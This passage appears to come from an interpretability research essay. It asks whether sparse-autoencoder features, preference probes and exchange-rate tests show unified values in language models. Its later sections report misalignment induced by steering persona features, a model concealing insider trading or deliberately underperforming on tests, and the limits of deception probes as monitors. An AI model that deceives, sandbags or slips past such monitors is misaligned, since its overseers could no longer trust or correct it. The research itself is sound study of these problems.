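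A dictionary with a separate feature for each direction needs both at strength 1 to rebuild h + m, which gives a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A merged feature could instead point along (h + m)/√2, which also has length 1, and rebuild h + m at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. The error is zero in both cases, so training favours the merged feature for its smaller penalty.

The general feature still has work to do in other situations. If the model gives 100 honest answers, 20 of them about medicine, two features can divide the work in either of these ways:

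| Arrangement | Penalty for each medical answer | Penalty for each other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Honesty" and "medical advice" | 2λ | λ | 120λ |
| "Honesty, except in medicine" and "honesty in medicine" | 1.41λ | λ | 108λ |

The arrangement with the lower penalty has an honesty feature that does not fire when the topic is medicine. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this pattern feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing where a more specific one takes over its role. They proved that absorption lowers the penalty without increasing the error whenever one feature occurs only when another does. Their proof allows the merged direction to be longer than 1, so the penalty in their version falls from 2λ to λ.

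If the autoencoder had room for only one feature, it would do best to learn something close to plain honesty, since that is present in all 100 answers. With more room, it could add merged features for law, finance and friendship, each of which would lower its training loss a little more. Eventually the general feature might never fire. The model in this example uses the same honesty direction throughout, and the only change is the larger dictionary.

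Absorption also happens in real models. Chanin and colleagues studied it using the first letters of words, where the right answer is known. One dictionary for Gemma-2-2B had a feature that fired on most words starting with S but not on "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for S, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the S direction. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. When the researchers first took out the feature's S component, removing the rest had no significant effect.

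"A is for Absorption" found absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire because a more specific feature carries its direction, in every dictionary it tested, including hundreds of public ones. Larger and sparser dictionaries had more of it. No single feature identified first letters as well as a linear probe. Similarly, a researcher who tracked only an honesty feature might wrongly conclude that a model stops representing honesty as a value when it gives medical advice, because a medical feature carries the honesty direction there.

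A single feature can be just as misleading. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms for honesty, one for medicine and one for business, whose directions have a cosine of 0.2 merely because both involve giving advice. If the two are equally common and the dictionary has room for only one feature, a direction halfway between them gives an average squared error of 0.40, while using either direction alone gives 0.48. With a small λ, the autoencoder would therefore learn one feature that looks like general honesty. Bricken and colleagues found a similar case in which a small dictionary had one feature for the letter P at the start of words. Larger dictionaries split it into features for P in different contexts, with different effects on the model's predictions.

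Feature splitting is poor evidence for shard theory, the view that different circumstances activate different values. Whether or not a model had a general value of honesty, a large dictionary would tend to contain many narrow honesty features, and a small one could contain a single feature.

### Is there a right size?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for canonical units, meaning units that are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Their results suggest that no single dictionary size provides them, because small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones contain units that can be broken down further.

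Researchers tested whether a smaller dictionary was complete by inserting features from a larger one. Some features made the rebuilt activations more accurate, which showed that the smaller dictionary had been missing information. One of these, in GPT-2, responded to the phrase "make sure" and had no counterpart in the smaller dictionary. Other features made the rebuilt activations less accurate because they duplicated existing features, though they could replace those features instead. A larger dictionary therefore finds new features as well as dividing old ones, so a narrow value feature may not be a product of splitting.

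To test whether features can be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It described 49,152 features as combinations of 2,304 simpler ones, using about four for each. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. The parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the original directions. But a language model given descriptions of the parts picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

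This counts against the idea that the most finely divided features are the true ones. "Honesty in medical advice" may, like the Einstein feature, be a convenient combination of parts that the model also uses elsewhere. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task and are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

Matryoshka autoencoders partly remedy the problem by training nested groups of features. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 65,536 features to reconstruct the activations not only as a whole but also with just the first 2,048 features, the first 6,144, and each of two larger groups. The loss adds up the errors at all five sizes. In the honesty example, if the smallest group had room only for the honesty feature, silencing that feature on medical advice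 would raise the group's squared error there from 1 to 2. This added error discourages the autoencoder from silencing the general feature, even after it learns a medical one.

The dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05 with an average of 40 active features per token, compared with 0.49 for a standard autoencoder. It used one feature for each first letter instead of three. But it explained 70% of the variation in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

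Nesting makes it easier to find a general honesty feature if the model has one, but researchers still have to decide which level of the hierarchy to count. There is also no guarantee that the same useful features will recur in another training run or at another level of sparsity, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes.

### Features for personas and values

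The best-known persona features come from Wang and colleagues, whose dictionary for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features. The ten with the strongest steering effects on misalignment included the toxic persona feature and several for sarcasm, including separate features for sarcastic bad advice, sarcasm in reported speech and sarcastic characters in fiction.

The three sarcasm features look like a split feature, since a smaller dictionary might well have had a single feature for sarcasm. Their directions were more alike than those of random features, though not equivalent. But the ten features differed in their effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts without making more factual errors, whereas steering with the feature for sarcasm in reported speech did increase factual errors. The feature for sarcasm in fiction most strongly affected how often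 the model gave absurd or satirical answers. These differences in behaviour are better evidence of distinct mechanisms than the number of features is.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four open-weight models. In Gemma 3 27B, one feature stood out. It responds to attempts to make an assistant "uncensored" or "evil", and steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, while harmful fine-tuning of the same model reached at most 35%. In Gemma 2 9B, steering with any one of three features made more than 30% of answers misaligned, and each feature produced a different kind of misalignment: fantasies of being worshipped, rigid rules about gender, or calls for mass mobilisation. Features picked at random from those most affected by fine-tuning almost never had such effects.

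The Gemma 3 dictionary contained one bad-character feature and the Gemma 2 dictionary several, which may partly reflect a real difference between the models. Splitting alone would tend to produce more such features in the larger dictionary, but Gemma 3's was the larger, with 262,000 features to Gemma 2's 131,000. The comparison remains uncertain because the models also differ in size and in the layers studied. Testing each model with several dictionary sizes would help to separate the effect of dictionary size from differences between the models.

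Dictionary size also affects how many features researchers count as shared between characters. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma-3-4B's features when it played the Assistant, a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog. They selected 108, 225 and 196 features at three successive depths, and all five characters shared 24, 20 and 9 of them, respectively. One feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions fired in at least 99.5% of samples for every character. By contrast, characters in stories the model wrote mostly lacked the features associated with the Assistant.

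The dictionaries had about 65,000 features at every depth, so dictionary size cannot explain why the characters shared fewer features in later layers. But the number of shared features could change with a different dictionary. If the feature for validating emotions split into a robot's version and a dog's version, the characters would share one fewer feature even though the model was the same. Danilov and colleagues partly allowed for this by keeping features that fired in as few as 40% of samples at the boundaries between turns, since a split feature covers only some of the cases. They also discarded features about equally active in every setting, which probably removed some of what the characters had in common.

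These studies mainly concern how characters talk and behave, but Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked at values more directly in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* They scored two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, on 17 values, such as resilience and sociability, using yes-or-no questions about everyday conduct. They then strengthened single features active on the words "your values". Each feature changed about four values on average, so the features did not correspond to values one to one. Giving the model a fictional name, job and personality changed an average of 14.6 values in Gemma-2B and 7.7 in Llama3-8B.

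### Tests that do not depend on dictionary size

One way to tell whether several narrow features belong to one value is to check whether they affect choices in the same way. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for honesty in medicine and another for honesty in law. Researchers could steer with each while the model chooses between an honest and a flattering reply on a range of topics. If both features are parts of a general honesty value, steering with either should make the model more likely to choose the honest reply, and so should steering with any narrower features they are split into. The sarcasm and toxic persona features would fail a similar test because they promote different kinds of misconduct.

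Researchers should also subtract the features, because features that seem interchangeable when added may have different effects when subtracted. Vetter and colleagues found that subtracting Gemma 2's feature for fantasies of worship reduced misalignment to about 1% in models fine-tuned on bad medical, legal or security advice. Subtracting the feature that induced misalignment most strongly did not work for all three kinds of advice.

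Researchers can test this without a dictionary by measuring the rank of the subspace required for transfer, which is the smallest number of independent directions that lets a probe trained in some contexts predict choices in new ones about as well as it could with more directions. In the honesty example, a probe trained on medical answers would find roughly h + m. It would still score honest legal answers above dishonest ones, because the honest ones also contain h. One direction is therefore enough for transfer, however many honesty features the dictionary contains. If medicine and law had unrelated directions, a probe trained on medicine would fail on law, and predicting both would take two directions.

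The results for preferences suggest that the rank is small but not always one. In Gemma, a single direction accounted for most of the transfer to new topics, but changing the persona affected at least two directions. The rank also depends on which contexts researchers include and how much accuracy they are willing to lose, so they should report both. A rank of one would show only that the contexts share a direction, because two personas can have opposite preferences along the same direction.

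The remaining test is whether changing one feature changes the others. Steering with strength α along the merged medical feature adds about 0.71α along the general honesty direction, so it should also make the model more honest about law. If medical and legal honesty were separate, it should have little effect on law. Researchers could also fine-tune a model to be less honest about medicine and then measure its honesty elsewhere. Such spillovers occur in emergent misalignment, and the internal changes from training on different kinds of bad advice often point in similar directions.

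Kang and colleagues provide the closest existing test for values. They estimated which values influence which others from models' answers under many roles and features, then checked these links with new roles and questions. When steering with features changed one value in Llama3-8B, the values it was predicted to influence changed 74% of the time, and the others 46%. In Gemma-2B, the figures were 57% and 51%, so the links predicted little. They also multiplied each feature's strength by 100, which could change several answers without showing how the model normally connects its values.

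Researchers could also apply these tests to the preference vector. The dictionary that Vetter and colleagues used for Gemma 3 27B covers layer 31, next to the layer where the preference probe predicts best. Comparing the vector with the features in that dictionary and in a smaller one would show whether it divides into narrower pieces, such as a liking for maths and a liking for fiction. Researchers could then steer with each piece on the words of a task, preferably at the earlier layers where steering works best, to test whether every piece makes the model choose that task more often, including on topics and under personas where the piece is not usually active.

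## Trade-offs on a common scale as the test of a value currency

A direction that shifts every choice the right way may encode only which option a model prefers. A value currency must also encode how strongly the model prefers it, on a scale shared by different kinds of options. This requires two things of the options' projections onto the direction. A given difference in projection must affect choices equally whether the options are two poems or a poem and a donation, and the model must be indifferent between options with equal projections. Lu, Song and Wang invoke the idea of a common currency for their Valence-Assent Axis, but an axis can separate approval from disapproval without meeting either requirement.

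### Why a correlation is not enough

Most of the evidence about preference directions consists of correlations, and correlations ignore units. Suppose three tasks have readings of 1, 2 and 3. These correlate perfectly with utilities of 1, 2 and 3, and just as perfectly with utilities of 10, 20 and 30, because

r(z, aU + b) = r(z, U)

for any positive a and any b. Here z stands for the readings and U for the utilities. A Celsius thermometer and a Fahrenheit one also correlate perfectly, yet 20 degrees is a warm room on the first and a hard frost on the second.

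Suppose the smaller utilities belong to three recipes and the larger ones to three donations, all fitted to the same set of choices. The direction predicts perfectly within each kind. But the best recipe and the best donation both have a reading of 3, while their utilities are 3 and 30, so equal readings don't mean the model is indifferent between them. The problem is worse between personas, because their utilities share no zero or unit. A probe could transfer perfectly from the Assistant to a pirate even if the same reading meant a mild preference in one persona and a strong preference in the other.

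Pooling the different kinds of items before computing the correlation reveals part of the mismatch. For the six items above, the correlation falls from 1 to about 0.42. The correlations that Gilg and colleagues found on held-out topics stayed high despite such pooling, so the probe placed unfamiliar topics roughly correctly on the Assistant's scale. But Gemma's correlation of 0.834 leaves about 30% of the variance unexplained. If all of that came from placing whole topics too high or too low, the probe could rank the tasks within each topic perfectly and still misplace a typical topic by about half a standard deviation.

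Steering provides the other partial evidence within one persona. Pushing one task up and the other down controlled Gemma's choices about as strongly on pairs of one harmful and one benign task as on other pairs. This would be surprising if harmful and benign tasks had entirely separate scales. However, the strongest pushes gave almost total control, and all curves that run from 1% to 99% look alike at the ends. Testing whether a push is worth the same for both kinds of task requires looking at the middle of the curve, where the model is close to indifferent.

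### A test with three goods

Some goods come in amounts but have no familiar prices, such as minutes of a stranger's headache prevented, trees planted, and lost family photographs recovered. The lack of familiar prices matters because a model could otherwise calculate consistent answers from market prices it had learned, whatever its preferences.

The first step is to measure the exchange rates. The researcher offers 30 trees against some number of headache minutes, gradually raises the minutes, and finds the point at which the model picks each option half the time, averaged over both orders of presentation. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) states the assumption behind this procedure as an axiom of continuity, which holds that a smooth path from an option worse than the reference to one better than it must pass through a point of indifference. Suppose the model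 is indifferent between 30 trees and 60 headache minutes, or 2 minutes per tree, and between 30 trees and 10 photographs, or 3 trees per photograph.

If both rates come from a common scale, they must multiply, so a photograph should be worth 6 minutes. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026), a paper about programs that quote prices for exchanging assets, gives the reason. When every rate is a ratio of slopes of one function f, the middle term cancels:

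(f₁/f₂) × (f₂/f₃) = f₁/f₃,

where f₁ is how fast f rises with the amount of the first good, and so on. In finance, a failure of this identity lets a trader profit by going round in a circle. Suppose the model, asked directly, values a photograph at 9 minutes instead of 6. It would then exchange 15 photographs for 45 trees, the trees for 90 minutes and the minutes for 10 photographs, losing five photographs through three trades that each seemed fair.

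The third rate has to come from direct comparisons between photographs and minutes. If the researcher fits one utility to each option and calculates all three rates from these utilities, the third rate will equal the product of the other two whatever the model is like. The amounts should also match along the chain (here 60 minutes, 30 trees and 10 photographs), because the hundredth tree may be worth less than the first.

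Consistent rates would show that the model's choices fit a common scale, but not that the preference direction carries it. The next step is therefore to record each option's reading z and fit

log(p / (1 − p)) = k(z₁ − z₂) + c,

where p is the probability of choosing the first option. For a currency, k should be the same for every pair of kinds, and c should be zero. Suppose k is 2 for trees against minutes but 0.5 for trees against photographs. A gap of 1 in the readings would then produce the favoured choice 88% of the time in the first case and only 62% in the second. Such a difference might just mean that the model chooses less consistently between some kinds of goods. A value of c far from zero is harder to excuse, because it means that the readings of one kind are systematically too high.

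To test whether the direction plays a causal role, the researcher steers along it on the words describing the 30 trees, then measures how much of another good cancels the push. If the trees now trade for 72 minutes instead of 60, the push is worth 12 minutes. At the rates already measured, it should also be worth 6 trees when the alternative is more trees, or 2 photographs when it is photographs. A push that only made the trees stand out would not be expected to convert at these rates. Pushes along random directions would serve as a control.

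Finally, the researcher repeats the test with other personas, topics and ways of asking. Exchange rates that stayed the same would indicate unified values, provided the model's beliefs about the goods also stayed the same. Suppose instead that a pirate persona wants 100 minutes for the 30 trees, where the Assistant wanted 60. If the direction's readings for the two options also become equal at 100 minutes, the direction is a currency that personas use at different rates. If the readings still become equal at 60, the direction represents the Assistant's valuations even when the pirate is choosing.

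### Exchange rates between lives

No published study seems to have carried out all these steps on a language model, but several have tried parts of them. Mazeika and colleagues estimated exchange rates from choices between quantities of goods, such as numbers of lives saved in different countries. They first fitted a utility to every quantity of every good, then fitted a curve to each good's utilities:

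U(N) = a·ln N + b.

Two quantities can be traded for each other when a model assigns them equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, measured in years of healthy life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny favouring any country's people if asked directly.

With these curves, a single rate can be misleading, because the rate between two goods is constant only if they have the same a. If the first good has a = 1 and b = 2.3, and the second has a = 2 and b = 0, one unit of the first is worth about 3 units of the second, but 100 units are worth only about 32. Small errors in a curve also grow enormously when it is extended beyond the quantities tested. One of the rates for named individuals was 6.4 × 10²¹, which probably reflects the curve more than any real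 willingness to trade.

These rates also cannot fail the multiplication test, because they all come from one fitted scale. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* applies a similar method to newer models and puts GPT-4o's rate at about 20 American lives per Nigerian life. Combined with a rate of 10 American lives per Japanese life, this implies two Japanese lives per Nigerian life, but the fit would have produced rates that agree in this way whatever answers the model gave.

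Critics also dispute what the model was comparing. Each prompt describes two observations about the world, and the model chooses which implied state it would prefer. It isn't told that saving one group means losing the other, so its answer can depend on how good each piece of news is, given what it already believes. For example, learning that someone in the United States has recovered from malaria is partly bad news, because it implies that someone there caught it. The model could therefore prefer to hear about a recovery in Nigeria without valuing Nigerian lives more.

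One reader reran the experiment with prompts that stated what would happen to both groups under each option. GPT-4o still ranked Japanese lives above American lives, but its exchange rate fell from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to about 1.7. If the two versions of the question are equivalent, the model's ranking is more stable than its rates, as one would expect from a readout of ranks rather than a currency. If they aren't equivalent, the change is not evidence about the model's values. Either way, the original rates are weak evidence of how many people GPT-4o would sacrifice in a real decision.

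### Points against pain and pleasure

Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, borrowed a method from animal research, where an animal may accept an uncomfortable temperature to reach better food. They had nine models play a game in which choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points, and told them to maximise their points. In one version, the prompt said that choosing 3 would also bring a moment of pain. In the other, it said that choosing 2 would also bring a moment of pleasure. The prompt gave the intensity either as a number from 1 to 10 or in words, from "extremely mild" up to "excruciating" or "exhilarating". Each model played 50 times at every intensity.

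The researchers counted a trade-off when most of a model's answers switched away from the maximum points above some intensity. Four models showed at least one:

| Model | Pain in numbers | Pain in words | Pleasure in numbers | Pleasure in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o mini | No | No | No | Yes |

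Some of the switches were sharp. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each extra point of pain on the numerical scale cut the odds of choosing 3 by 94%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 didn't weigh the two goods against each other. They avoided even the mildest pain and almost always ignored even the greatest pleasure.

A model that refuses even the mildest pain may have no rate of exchange between pain and points, or it may have one that the game cannot reveal because the painful option never earns more than one extra point. Offering 30 or 3,000 points for that option would help to separate these cases. Keeling and colleagues suggest that safety training may hide a graded representation of pain behind a blanket rule against harm. They also found signs that some models misread the scale. For example, Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but accepted "excruciating" pain, as though the second were milder.

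The results therefore give each model at most a threshold, which often depends on whether the prompt uses numbers or words. They also don't show whose values the model applies. Keeling and colleagues consider the possibility that a model represents how strongly pain motivates people and uses this representation to imitate them, without being motivated by it. The game would then engage a shared value concept.

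Bianco and Shiller found a similar dependence on format in Gemma-2-9B. The model avoided pain almost completely on both scales. It often gave up a point for pleasure when the prompt described the pleasure with a number, but mostly maximized points when the prompt used words. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) extended the method to rewards and penalties that do not mention pain or pleasure. This is useful because the word "pain" may itself trigger a refusal that has little to do with how a model weighs its options.

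### Newer models, money and games

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* covers models from 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It ranks people, companies and countries using several question wordings, such as which of two people the model trusts more or cares about more. Some of the data files have "exchange rates" in their names, but the questions never vary the amount of anything. The scores therefore predict how often the model picks one name over another, but not how much of one good it would give up for another.

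*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* does estimate rates, using three games in which a model's moves affect its own earnings, a partner's earnings and the environment. It assumes the utility function

U = m[(1 − s)X + sY] − q|X − Y| + eE,

up to a constant factor. X and Y are the model's and the partner's earnings, and E is the environmental outcome. The weights m, q and e apply to money, inequality and the environment, and s is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner. With m = 0.6, s = 0.25, q = 0 and e = 0.4, the model's own token counts for 0.45 and the partner's for 0.15, so the model would give up one token if the partner gained more than three.

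The researchers fitted these weights to choices by Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, separately for each game. At the same time, they estimated how much each model's choices reflected short-sighted planning, habit or chance, to avoid mistaking a planning error for selfishness. Weights from one game helped predict play in the others. When the researchers prompted the models with 24 sets of priorities, the fitted weights broadly followed the instructions but differed between games.

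This is some evidence that the rates persist across tasks, but not that they are constant. The study can't test whether the rates multiply, because a single utility function generates all of them. The exchange rates between lives have the same limitation.

The closest existing test of that is by Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a written description of a person's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In one type of question, the models estimated the most the person would pay for an item. In another, they saw two offers and estimated how much the price of the second would have to change to make the person indifferent between the two. If the person would pay up to $300 for one room and $380 for another, and both cost the same, the price of the second room should have to rise by $80.

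Because every good is already priced in dollars, trade-offs can be added as differences instead of multiplied as rates. The direct difference between two offers should therefore equal the sum of the differences along any chain of offers between them. Ford and colleagues found that the direct difference and the sum disagreed by more than chance would explain in 6% to 69% of comparisons, depending on the model. Answers to the two types of question disagreed more often, in 42% to 88% of comparisons, and in 2% to 13% they clearly favoured opposite offers.

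The researchers then fitted a single set of dollar values to all the answers. The typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. A single scale is therefore a good approximation for flights and apartments, even though it fails a strict statistical test. The larger disagreement between question types suggests that tests for a currency should measure rates with a fixed question format before changing the format. These answers concern somebody else's preferences, so they test a value concept. A model might predict a traveller's preferences inconsistently and still make its own choices on a stable scale.

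### The same dispute about brains

Neuroscientists have debated for two decades whether brains use a common currency, and some of their experiments closely match the steps above. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between varying amounts of two juices. The choices gave an exchange rate, such as three drops of one juice for one of the other. Some neurons responded to the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and the exchange rate implied by their firing roughly matched the one in the monkey's choices. In 2008 they added a third juice. Multiplying the rate between the first and second juices by the rate between the second and third gave the rate between the first and third, as a common scale requires. Neurons typically responded to a juice the same way regardless of the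 alternative.

Different juices are still goods of one kind, but in 2009 Vikram Chib and colleagues scanned people's brains while they made decisions about food, other consumer goods and money. Activity in an overlapping part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with value for all three. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reviewed such studies in 2012 and argued that the region represents value on a common scale. But overlapping correlations have the weakness described earlier, since the same level of activity could correspond to $1 for a snack and $5 for a mug. A brain scan also averages over many neurons, so separate groups of neurons within the overlapping area could represent the values of snacks and mugs.

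Daniel McNamee and colleagues addressed the second problem in 2013 by looking at patterns of activity instead of the average level. They checked whether a pattern that distinguished high from low value in one category also did so in others, much as researchers test a preference probe on new topics. They found such a pattern in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, and found patterns specific to food and to consumer goods further down. A common code and category-specific codes can therefore exist together, as they seem to in Gemma, where the first direction generalises to new topics and later ones do not. Distinguishing high from low value in a new category doesn't establish how much of one good is worth a given amount of another, so this experiment shows less than the ones with juice.

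Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv challenged the whole approach in 2021, arguing that brains may not compute economic value by default. Choices can look as though they maximise value even when they come from simple rules or directly learned tendencies to act, and neurons that appear to respond to value may be responding to something correlated with it. A monkey might learn to take the apple juice whenever there is at least three times as much of it as of the other juice, without assigning a value to either. A language model that has learned to decline harmful tasks and pick short ones could likewise be doing so without assigning values to the tasks.

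Defenders have two main replies. The first is Sripada's point that a mechanistic currency need not obey the axioms of economic theory. The second is experimental evidence from 2020, when Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues, including Padoa-Schioppa, reported that weak electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex raised the value of individual offers and biased monkeys' choices in predictable ways, while stronger stimulation made choices more erratic. A learned rule about amounts of juice does not by itself predict these results. Researchers could get similar evidence for a language model by steering one option and measuring how much of another good offsets the effect, but the goods would need to be less alike than two juices.

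### Comparable without a common unit

A model could also fail the currency test because the goods themselves lack a common unit of value. The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes this from the claim that the goods can't be compared. Mozart and Michelangelo were creative in such different ways that no unit seems to measure both, yet each was plainly more creative than a mediocre painter. Chang holds that two such goods can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal. Her view is less pessimistic than Walasek and Brown's.

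Chang's argument relies on small improvements. Suppose a person finds that a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse than a cup of tea, and that a slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea tastes better than the original. If the coffee and the original tea were exactly equal, the more fragrant tea would have to taste better than the coffee. But the person may reasonably judge that it doesn't. A single number for each drink cannot represent all three judgements.

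Mazeika and colleagues took GPT-4o to be indifferent between $3,000 and a car because it answered "A" in both orders. A follow-up could offer $3,300 instead. If the model values money and cars on a common scale, the extra $300 should tip the choice towards the money, at least slightly. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders while reliably preferring $3,300 to $3,000, it may treat the money and the car as on a par, or its preference may be too weak to overcome a habit of answering "A". Researchers could distinguish these explanations using the probabilities the model assigns to each answer, since a weak preference should shift them a little with every added dollar even while the answer stays the same.

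## What a claim of generalization across contexts has to show

Most of the evidence for shared preference representations comes from directions that transfer from one context to another. Researchers have drawn wrong conclusions from similar results before, on subjects from grammar to deception, and each mistake suggests a test that a claim about preferences should pass.

### Liars and fanatics

Deception probes are a close precedent, because they also have to work on characters outside their training data. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and on role-playing scenarios, then applied them to more realistic cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on a test. According to Mahadik and Skapars's summary, the probes did well in several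 of these settings but were not robust enough to serve as the only defence. Developers mostly use such probes to decide when to run a classifier that needs more compute.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars but Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) describes a more basic limit of deception probes. A liar represents one thing as true and says another, which leaves a mismatch for a probe to detect. A model that sincerely believes in a harmful aim has nothing to hide, so a deception probe can miss it however harmful its behaviour is. Gilg and colleagues add that researchers have to train a deception probe on some set of characters, and a model that deceives people in practice may be playing a character quite unlike them.

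The Assistant's preference probe had some success when Gemma was prompted to play a villain, but none when Qwen was trained to be a sadist. Success with prompted characters may therefore be weak evidence of success with trained ones, although the two results also came from different models.

Probes for truth suggest that generalization may be a matter of degree. Mahadik and Skapars cite a "truthfulness spectrum hypothesis", according to which models represent truth along many directions, some general and others specific to one domain. Preference may work the same way, since several directions in Gemma predicted choices on familiar topics but only one predicted choices on new topics.

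### How a probe can be right for the wrong reason

A probe with enough freedom can memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this matters for probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their control task gives every word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. They define

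selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could have reached it largely by memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer seems to matter. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

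Later work questioned how to build the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unlike language and fairly trivial because they give each word only one label, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a model with random weights and found substantially lower accuracy. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the activations and the probe's capacity to memorise.

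Assigning each task a random utility would reveal little about a preference probe. Each task appears only once in the data, so random utilities leave nothing to carry over, and any probe should score about zero on held-out tasks. A useful control has to preserve the shortcut that researchers suspect. For example, the probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict success from a model's activations, but they could do so merely by detecting an activation's position in the text, since some positions have higher success rates. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 real probes beat these controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in another.

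For preferences, the equivalent control would be to shuffle utilities among the tasks within each topic. Any remaining accuracy would come from each topic's average utility. Gilg and colleagues do not appear to report this control, though their tests on unseen topics address much of the same concern.

High selectivity is not enough to show that activations encode preferences, since a probe that detected only harmfulness would also be selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode whatever property is being probed.

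A text-only baseline measures how well the words alone predict the result. It should be as strong as possible, since almost any probe on a large model will beat a crude one. Bianco and Shiller could separate prompts about pain from prompts about pleasure perfectly (an AUC of 1.00) at the first layers of Gemma-2-9B, where the network has done almost no processing, so they also fitted a model to word counts alone. Berg and Kaiser used identical text in every condition, so wording could not explain differences between conditions.

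Researchers also need to hold out whole topics and datasets instead of random examples. In Mahadik and Skapars's study, flattery probes worked well within one group of datasets but poorly on another, and a random split of the pooled data could have hidden this difference. Some tests of the Valence-Assent Axis don't use such a split by topic or dataset. Lu and colleagues derived the axis from 134 opinions on 30 topics, then steered the model's judgements on all 175 opinions, including those 134, because the effects had looked similar on the rest. Their tests on news headlines and alphabetical order do use new material.

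A probe may transfer well between two contexts only because the preferences in them are similar, so a claim of transfer should use the correlation between those preferences as a baseline, as Gilg and colleagues do. This baseline is 0.51 for the mathematician and strategist personas, which is higher than the average correlation of 0.44 that Gilg and colleagues found when they applied each persona's probe to the others.

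Finally, probes need to be tested in a context that reverses the preference. The factuality probe of Lampinen and colleagues seemed sound until it was tested in an "opposite day" context, where it turned out to depend partly on which answer the model was supposed to give. This test also needs the text-only baseline, because the wording that reverses a preference may by itself reverse a probe's scores, as a prompt to lie did for the text encoder.

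### When steering works only on average

Researchers often report how far a steering vector moves a model on average. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each question separately, using 40 datasets and two chat models. Each question had two possible answers, one of which expressed a trait. They steered at seven strengths and recorded

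m = logit(answer with the trait) − logit(other answer),

where a logit is the model's raw score for a token. The slope of m against the steering strength shows how well steering works. On several datasets the slope was negative for almost half of the questions, which means that steering towards the trait made the model less likely to express it.

Part of the variation came from the layout of the questions. Tan and colleagues randomised whether A or B expressed the trait, but some vectors still worked better when it was A and others when it was B. Balancing the training data cannot remove this bias, because the bias is in how the model responds to steering. They also extracted vectors with ordinary prompts and applied them under prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. The vectors often kept working, but less well on average, and they transferred best where the unsteered model behaved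 similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for claims about personas, because the personas that best test a direction are those that behave least like the Assistant.

Later studies found the same unreliability and began to explain it. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), between 29% and 43% of samples moved the wrong way, depending on the type of prompt used to train the vector. A related thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors work more reliably when the training pairs all differ in a similar direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used a signal-to-noise ratio:

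SNR = ‖μ‖² / (variance with the trait + variance without it).

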